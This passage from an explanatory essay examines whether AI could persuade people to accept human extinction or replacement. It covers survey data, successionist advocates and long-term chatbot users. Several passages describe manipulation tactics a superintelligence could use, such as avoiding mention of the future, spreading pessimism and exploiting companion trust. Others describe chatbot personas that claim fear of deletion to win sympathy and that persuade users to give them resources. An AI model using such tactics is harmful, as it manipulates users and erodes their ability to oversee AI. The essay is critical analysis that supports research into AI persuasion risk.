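in each group, or 1,600 altogether, and about 2,000 at the start if a fifth drop out before the end. Follow-ups after two weeks, a month and six months should include new scenarios, so that nobody could succeed by remembering an old answer. Some participants should get only the AI's recommendation, without its reasons, to show whether the argument itself had done any of the work. The most informative participants would be those who had said at the start that no benefit could justify human extinction. If they moved as far as everyone else, people's most firmly held values would offer less protection than most of us assume.

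Even in this version, a chatbot that makes a strong case that humanity should end could seriously harm someone who already doubts that life is worth living. The researchers would therefore have to screen volunteers for depression and tell everyone afterwards what the AI had left out.

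## Surveys, advocates of replacement and long-term chatbot users

Some people already accept human extinction, and a few look forward to it, without any argument from a superintelligence. Surveys give a rough idea of how common these views are and show how much people's answers depend on what a question brings to mind.

### How bad people think extinction would be

In *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) asked 183 Americans whether human extinction would be bad, and 78% said it would. To test how many people share Parfit's view that losing the last survivors is far worse than all the deaths before that, the researchers then asked British participants to rank three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that "immediately kills 80% of the world's population", and one that kills 100%.

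People who ranked no catastrophe as best, a catastrophe that kills 80% of humanity as second and one that kills everyone as worst then had to say which difference was greater, the one between the first and second outcomes or the one between the second and third. Only 23% chose the latter. People who choose it think that extinction is *uniquely bad*, since killing the last fifth of humanity adds fewer deaths but also ends humanity's future.

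Other participants read one of four altered versions, and the researchers repeated the whole study with Americans. The table gives the share in each group who found extinction uniquely bad.

| Version | What people read | British | American |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | The catastrophe kills 80% or 100% of people | 23% | 19% |
| Zebras | It kills 80% or 100% of the world's zebras | 44% | 35% |
| Sterility | It leaves 80% or 100% of people unable to have children | 47% | 29% |
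| Reminder | As in the basic version, with a request to consider the long-term consequences | 50% | 39% |
| Utopia | As in the basic version, but unless everyone dies, humanity goes on to a very long and happy future | 77% | 67% |

The reminder is the best test of framing because it changes almost nothing about the outcomes. Participants read that humanity could recover from losing 80% of its members and go on to a long future, but would have no future if everyone died. Most adults could have worked this out, yet the reminder more than doubled the share who found extinction uniquely bad. It may also have corrected a misunderstanding, since some people who read the basic version could have assumed that humanity would never recover from an 80% loss. The request to think about the long term was also a strong hint about which answer the researchers had in mind.

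The utopian version gave new information as well as changing the framing. It described "a future which is better than today in every conceivable way", without wars, crime or depression, and added that extinction would destroy all human knowledge and culture. Someone who cares more about losing a wonderful future than a mediocre one is responding sensibly to that information.

These percentages leave out everyone who ranked the outcomes differently. Including them changes the British results little, with the share who found extinction uniquely bad rising from 19% in the basic version to 67% in the utopian one. The exclusion matters more for a group of Oxford students, because 34 of the 99 who read the basic version did not give the expected ranking. Some may have thought that survivors of such a disaster would be so miserable that extinction was kinder. Of the other 65 students, 37% found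 extinction uniquely bad, compared with 77% of those who read the utopian version.

The researchers also recruited people who thought the most important cause was reducing the risk of human extinction or a comparable disaster. Of the 28 who read the basic version and ranked the outcomes as expected, 24 found extinction uniquely bad without any reminder.

A superintelligence that wanted people to accept extinction could learn from these results to avoid mentioning the future. Promising that nobody would be killed might make it less persuasive. British participants were twice as likely to find extinction uniquely bad when the catastrophe caused sterility instead of death, presumably because they had no deaths to think about and paid more attention to the children who would never be born. The increase among Americans was smaller and could have been due to chance.

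But thinking extinction isn't uniquely bad is very different from accepting it. Someone who thinks the first 80% of deaths matter more than the last 20% may be horrified by both. The altered wording changed how people compared two disasters, and nobody in the study had to decide whether to allow either one.

The case for machine successors would involve the same happy future as the utopian version, but with machines living in it instead of humans. None of the versions asked about that exchange. The first group of Americans did rate whether a happy person coming into existence makes the world better, and their average answer was 4.45 on a scale from 1 to 7, barely above the midpoint. An AI that tried to justify replacement by adding up the welfare of billions of new minds would rely on a premise that the public is lukewarm about.

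An AI might do better by making people pessimistic about the future. In the same group, those who expected a better future also tended to think extinction would be worse, with a fairly strong correlation of 0.51 (1 would be perfect). An AI could try to weaken people's objection to extinction by persuading them that their grandchildren's lives would be wretched, without mentioning machines.

### The minority who would not mind

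In *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* (2026), Coleman, Caviola and colleagues asked two groups of Americans and one group in China whether human extinction within the next hundred years would be good, bad or neither. In each group, 66% to 70% said it would be bad, 6% to 9% said good, and 21% to 27% said neither.

Only 12 to 17 people in each group called extinction good, and a few of them may have been joking or clicking at random. The many more who said "neither" may matter more to a persuader, because an AI that needs only acquiescence would have no objection to overcome. Still, it is hard to believe that a fifth or more of the population is indifferent to eight billion deaths. Most participants said they had pictured a catastrophe that killed everyone and caused great suffering, but some who answered "neither" may have been judging the empty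 world afterwards, since nobody would be left to mind it.

Participants thought a painful extinction would be worse than a painless one, but on average they considered even a painless one bad. The reasons they endorsed most strongly included the loss of all human progress, a duty to protect future generations, and the pain of the people dying. Many ordinary people therefore seem to hold something like the further-loss view, even if they don't think of the future first when a question mentions billions of deaths.

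Coleman and colleagues also ran two experiments that help show whether people follow an argument to its conclusion. In the first, they asked 1,000 Americans how likely extinction would have to be this century before preventing it should become society's highest priority. Some first answered the same question about the death of everyone in a city of one million. This made the stakes of extinction more obvious and lowered the typical answer from 20% to 9.5%. For many people, the new threshold was below the risk they believed we faced, so by their own standards preventing extinction should have been the top priority. Yet when people who had answered the city question weighed it against healthcare, education and other causes, they gave it hardly any more priority than those who hadn't.

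The second experiment, with 568 participants, tested a fifteen-minute exercise in multiplying the probability of a disaster by the harm it would do. The training didn't change people's priorities either. The arguments were for protecting humanity, not replacing it, and a fifteen-minute exercise is less persuasive than an AI that could keep arguing for much longer. But the results suggest that an AI could persuade someone of each premise in the case for replacement without changing their opinion of replacement.

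The way a question is asked also affects how important people say it is to reduce the risk of extinction, so a persuader could quote whichever survey result suited its argument. When Coleman and colleagues asked about this by itself, 63% of Americans agreed that it should be the very highest priority of governments and society. When another group ranked it among eight issues, it came sixth on average, behind law and order and ahead of transport.

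### What pollsters ask about machines

Few surveys seem to ask people directly whether they would accept replacement by machines. The best-known survey of AI researchers, from 2023, asked 2,778 of them several questions about extinction. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) quotes one about the probability that AI would cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". The median answer among the 1,321 people who received this version was 5%, and the mean was 16.2%. When the audience at a Harvard event answered a similar question, the median was around 50%.

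These answers are forecasts, so a researcher who says 5% may think extinction would be the worst thing that could ever happen or no great loss. The question also combines extinction with disempowerment, so someone who expects humans to survive, well cared for but powerless, would give the same kind of answer as someone who expects them all to die.

A poll by Rasmussen and the Heartland Institute, an American think tank, is closer to the subject, but it asked about giving an AI power, not about human extinction or replacement. Beliefnet reports that 41% of 1,496 likely voters under 40 supported giving an advanced AI control of most public policy decisions, and that 35% would give one control of the world's largest militaries. The supporters may have a low opinion of politicians. Wanting a competent administrator doesn't mean accepting extinction, and most of them presumably expected to live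 under the AI's government. Their answers would still matter if governments acted on them, because an AI that commanded every large army would no longer need anyone's consent for what it did.

*Why They Disagree* offers some indirect evidence about experts. It examines 209 conclusions about existential risk that guests reached on the Lex Fridman podcast, and finds that optimists and pessimists mostly disagree about what AI will do and how quickly. Yann LeCun, who thinks the danger is overstated, and Roman Yampolskiy, who thinks a superintelligence cannot be controlled, both treat human extinction as unacceptable. But across the podcast's wider range of subjects, speakers left more than two-fifths of their value judgements unstated. People who leave their values unstated usually assume that everyone shares them, but not quite everyone thinks human extinction is unacceptable.

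### People who welcome a successor

In September 2025, people who want AI to replace humanity met at the New York Academy of Sciences for an invitation-only symposium. Sigal Samuel, who attended, describes it in Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026). The organiser, AI market researcher Daniel Faggella, wants to build a "Worthy Successor", an AI so far beyond us that we would be glad to see it take our place. He compares consciousness to a flame and humanity to the torch that currently carries it. If AI could carry the flame further and produce kinds of bliss and moral value we cannot imagine, he thinks we should let it.

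One speaker, the former congressman Brad Carson, said he wanted AI to remain a tool. Faggella replied that this was probably the only room in the country where most people disagreed with Carson. Over drinks afterwards, a researcher from a major AI company told Samuel that it would be all right if no humans survived, because AI systems had learned from human writing and so the human spirit would live on in them. "I'm okay with it," he said. A biologist preferred merging people with machines, and expected only a select group to survive.

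The researcher's reason for accepting extinction is weak. A library also preserves human writing, and hardly anyone would think humanity had survived because its books had. He may have had better reasons that he didn't mention. But if this one was enough to reconcile him to the death of everyone he knows, he didn't need a superintelligence to persuade him.

Richard Sutton puts the view more cautiously. He told the Wall Street Journal, as Landymore reports in *Top AI Industry Figures Secretly Hoping AI Will Wipe Out Humankind*, that there is nothing sacred about human beings and that most species go extinct. He thinks our disappearance "would be OK" if we were keeping the universe from being as good as it could be. Many people who would never attend Faggella's symposium might accept such a conditional claim, but people can forget the condition. Jan Kulveit observes in *The Memetics of AI Successionism*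 that advocates often defend the modest claim that some form of succession might one day be desirable, then argue as though they had shown that the form we are likely to get is good.

Larry Page's views are harder to establish, because we know of them mainly from other people. The physicist Max Tegmark recalls him arguing at Elon Musk's birthday party in 2015 that digital life was the "natural and desirable next step" in cosmic evolution. Tegmark's account relies on memory, but it fits other reports that Page accused Musk of prejudice in favour of his own species.

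Eleven years later, Musk himself alarmed people with a post on X. According to Torres (2026) in *Would the Singularity Foment War?*, Musk wrote on 5 October 2026 that spreading superintelligence to the stars would be "a great success condition for a biological bootloader". A bootloader is the small program that starts a computer and then hands over to the main system. Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of the AI industry, took Musk to mean that he was ready to replace humans with machines.

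That is a natural reading, but the post doesn't say what should happen to the bootloader afterwards. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, used the same comparison in 2017 for an outcome he hoped to avoid. According to The Nation's *The “Merge” With AI Has Already Begun*, he wrote that we could either be the bootloader for digital intelligence and then fade away, or work out how to merge with it. He has since said that OpenAI wants to build tools for people and "not entities to replace them".

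People who hope to merge with machines make the movement's size hard to estimate. Torres (2026), in *“AI Successionism” Is Dangerously Misleading*, argues that the usual label hides a much larger group in Silicon Valley, who reject replacement by separate machines but want transformed versions of themselves to take over from our species. Torres is right that such a plan could also end with no biological humans. But people who want to transform themselves still want a place in the future, and many would fight an AI that offered them none. Counting them with the researcher at the hotel bar would make his view look far more popular than it is.

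Vox also applies a loose standard for who belongs. It describes the physicist Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement called effective accelerationism and wrote that it has "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate". It then says that leading figures in technology have joined the movement, and mentions an investor who put its abbreviation in his social media profile. The investor may agree with Verdon that humans are dispensable, or he may just like fast technological progress.

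There are probably few committed advocates. Jaron Lanier, a pioneer of virtual reality who knows many people in the industry, thinks so too, but says they hold very influential positions. Samuel saw people from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI at the symposium, as well as members of think tanks that help shape American AI policy. Attending doesn't imply agreement, since Carson and Samuel were there too. Some powerful people reject the idea. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* quotes Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, as writing that we should not be okay with a "handover" of society to AI.

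### Did argument persuade them?

The advocates show that people can come to accept replacement without a superintelligence persuading them. Knowing how they came to accept it would be more useful. If ordinary arguments converted them, much better arguments might convert many more people, but we can learn little from them about how everyone else would respond if they were unusual to begin with.

A symposium can't settle this, because the organiser chose whom to invite. New York has more than eight million inhabitants. If only one in ten thousand of them already welcomed machine successors, that would be over 800 people, and an organiser could fill a large lecture hall with them without persuading anyone. AI companies select people too, though less deliberately. Someone who finds the idea of thinking machines repulsive is unlikely to spend ten years learning to build them, and someone who comes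 to find it repulsive may leave. Tangermann, in *Top AI Researchers Meet to Discuss What Comes After Humanity*, repeats Faggella's boast that a similar gathering in San Francisco attracted founders of companies worth between $100 million and $5 billion. Those guests were even less like the general public.

The writer David Shapiro offers some evidence that arguments can affect whether people accept replacement. In *AI is not your tool or slave. It is your successor*, Shapiro (2026) says he used to believe humans were only a stepping stone to a higher form of life. He no longer does, but he still calls the arguments compelling. His case is encouraging in one way, because it shows that someone can give up the conclusion of an argument for replacement while still finding the argument compelling. But this is one person's account of himself, and people are often wrong about why they changed their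 minds.

Social pressure could produce the same pattern without much argument. Qureshi, summarising a podcast interview about Silicon Valley's culture, says that "doomer" has become the lowest-status label there, and that people gain status by announcing something disruptive, such as a plan to automate all human labour. A young engineer who wants his colleagues' respect may joke about human obsolescence at first and gradually come to believe in it. The same pressure could keep others quiet about their doubts, making the view seem more common than it is.

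The blog post *why i am not a successionist* claims that a large fraction of people working on AI safety would endorse replacement by a sufficiently good AI. This is weak evidence because it is one person's impression, and someone who often argues about this subject will meet an unusual number of people with strong views on it. A better test would be to survey students before they enter the industry and again five years later, including those who had left. If the students who later joined AI companies were already more favourable to replacement at the start, that would be selection. If their views moved further afterwards than other people's did, something in the job would have changed them, though not necessarily an argument.

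Many people in the industry may not hold the view but may simply have stopped resisting it. Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, describes a man at a large AI company who expects a superintelligence to rule humanity permanently. He told her that he did not prefer this outcome, but that nobody could now stop it and he feared extinction more. She was struck by how casually he said this, and after three weeks in San Francisco she found that his attitude was not unusual.

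He is a real example of resigned acquiescence, and an especially odd one, because he is helping to build what he says nobody can stop. In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) define control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. By that definition, people can lose control before a machine takes it, if they become so sure of the outcome that they stop trying to set goals of their own. A thousand people like him might be more useful than a hundred enthusiasts to an AI trying to eliminate or replace humanity, because they do the work and nobody considers them dangerous.

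### Kulveit's explanation

Kulveit thinks ideas about replacement spread mainly because they relieve discomfort, such as the cognitive dissonance of building AI while knowing its dangers. Someone who decides that machines ought to inherit the world no longer has to choose between his job and his conscience, because he now sees the possible disaster as an achievement.

People other than the builders are under strain too. It is sad to think that machines may soon make our skills and creations unimportant, and frightening to think about everyone dying. People also want to be on the winning side, and after a few centuries of rising prosperity they have learned to see technological progress as usually good. A belief that removes all these discomforts at once would have a great advantage over other beliefs. Kulveit suggests that nobody needs to design such a belief. People combine familiar ideas,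 such as guilt about what humans have done to other animals, the comparison of AIs with children, and the feeling that history has a direction. They repeat the combinations that make them feel better, and others pick those up.

Researchers could test his account. It predicts that the strain, and with it belief in replacement, should be greatest among people who work close to the development of powerful AI, and should grow as such AI gets nearer. The anecdotes fit, since Samuel and Teslo both met their examples among people from AI companies. But the same concentration would appear if people inclined to this belief were more likely to join the industry. A rise in the belief over time among people already working there would be stronger evidence for his account.

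The account may explain why people believe something reassuring, but it also doesn't explain why a few of them choose the most shocking option. As Kulveit acknowledges, there are more popular ways to relieve the same discomfort. An engineer can tell himself that the risk is low, or that it is better for responsible people to build AI first. Both beliefs are much easier to explain to family than acceptance of human extinction. The few who accept extinction may have followed the arguments further than their colleagues, or they may enjoy shocking people.

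Explaining why a belief spreads does not show that it is false. Kulveit thinks this one is false and dangerous, but he says his main argument is about why it spreads, not whether it is true. Critics can explain almost anyone's beliefs this way. People who warn that AI will kill us may enjoy feeling that they know a momentous secret, and people who insist that humans are irreplaceable may find that belief comforting. If a flattering motive were enough to refute a belief, all three groups would be wrong, which is impossible because some of their beliefs contradict each other.

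Kulveit also warns against confusing progress in persuasion with progress in moral philosophy. If each new AI system converts more people to the view that machines deserve to inherit the Earth, the systems might only be getting better at persuasion, rather than discovering a moral truth. His evidence is that some characters played by ChatGPT's GPT-4o model have already persuaded users to give them resources, become emotionally dependent on them and campaign for AI rights. The model's success with those users is hardly a sign of moral wisdom, since few people would want GPT-4o to run the future.

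### Long conversations with chatbots

Long-term chatbot users are the closest we have to people whom an AI has influenced over months of conversation. Most participants in the experiments on policy and giving had only one short conversation.

Kulveit describes how such conversations could spread beliefs about AI without anybody intending it. A chatbot can play many characters, or personas. If a persona bores its user, she closes the window and it is gone. But if it tells her that it is conscious and afraid of being deleted, she may come back to it, protect it, and show other people how to produce the same character. Over many users, the personas that survive will tend to be those best at winning sympathy. These personas often talk about a partnership between humans and AI and offer grand theories of history. One recurring type is known for talking about "spirals".

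AI companies exert the opposite pressure because they want products that seem harmless. They often instruct their chatbots to deny being conscious and to seem content to serve. According to Kulveit, the usual characters of models such as Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4.5 fall somewhere in between, treating succession as possible in theory while stressing the need to protect humans. Neither pressure has much to do with whether the chatbot is conscious.

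So chatbots mostly seem to spread a mild version of the view. A user is much more likely to hear that humans and AIs share a cosmic destiny than that humans should die out. The belief that a chatbot is conscious is one premise of the case for replacement, but someone who loves her chatbot and wants it to have legal rights may also want her children to inherit the Earth. To get her to accept replacement, an AI would still have to persuade her that humans and AIs can't coexist.

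It is hard to say how often chatbots change people's larger beliefs in this way. Kulveit gives no figures, and neither does Landymore, who says AI products are driving many users "off the deep end". Individual stories can't establish the rate, however many there are. Suppose, with invented figures, that 500 million people use chatbots regularly, and that one adult in 5,000 would become convinced of a secret cosmic mission each year even without chatbots. That would be 100,000 regular users a year. Many of them would talk to their chatbot about the mission, and their families would find the conversations afterwards. If chatbots raised the number by half, there would be 150,000 cases, and most would contain nothing to show whether they would have happened without chatbots.

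Strange beliefs can also be a cause of heavy chatbot use rather than a result of it. A man who has begun to believe that he is on the verge of a great discovery may exhaust his friends' patience and turn to a chatbot, which is available at any hour. By the time anyone notices, he has been talking to it for hours a day, and it looks like the source of a belief he already had. Loneliness, drugs or lack of sleep might also lead to both heavy use and strange beliefs.

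A complete record of the conversations would show who first mentioned the mission and whether the chatbot encouraged it, ignored it or argued against it. If a man had only asked for help with a spreadsheet, and the chatbot told him over several weeks that he had awakened its mind, it would be reasonable to think the chatbot had contributed. Even then, we wouldn't know what would have happened with a different model, or with no chatbot at all. To find out, researchers would need to compare similar people who used different systems, ideally with the systems assigned at random and a plan for stopping if anyone became unwell.

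Some of what keeps people talking to chatbots is harmless. *Why They Disagree* contrasts Eugenia Kuyda, founder of the chatbot company Replika, with the neuroscientist Andrew Huberman. Huberman doesn't dispute Kuyda's evidence that artificial companions reduce loneliness, but he questions whether the comfort they provide is the kind of good we should be measuring. If the comfort is real, users have a sensible reason to come back and some reason to trust the companion. That would give a manipulative AI an advantage that the debating champions in the experiments didn't have.

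LeCun expects personal AI assistants to solve this problem. He predicts that everyone will have one at least as smart as any AI that tries to persuade them, and that it will block the attempt much as a spam filter blocks junk mail. That could work well against a stranger's chatbot. It would not protect users if the assistant itself were persuading them, or if the same company had trained both systems and given them the same leanings. In either case, users who relied on the assistant would have given up their own defences.

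The dramatic cases may also distract us from the changes that matter most for replacement. If a man quits his job to free an imprisoned machine mind, his family will notice, and perhaps a doctor or a journalist will too. But nobody will notice a woman who talks to a pleasant assistant for five years and gradually comes to feel that it is wiser than the people she knows and that machines would run the world better. She sleeps well and goes to work, and she might tell a pollster that human extinction would be neither good nor bad.
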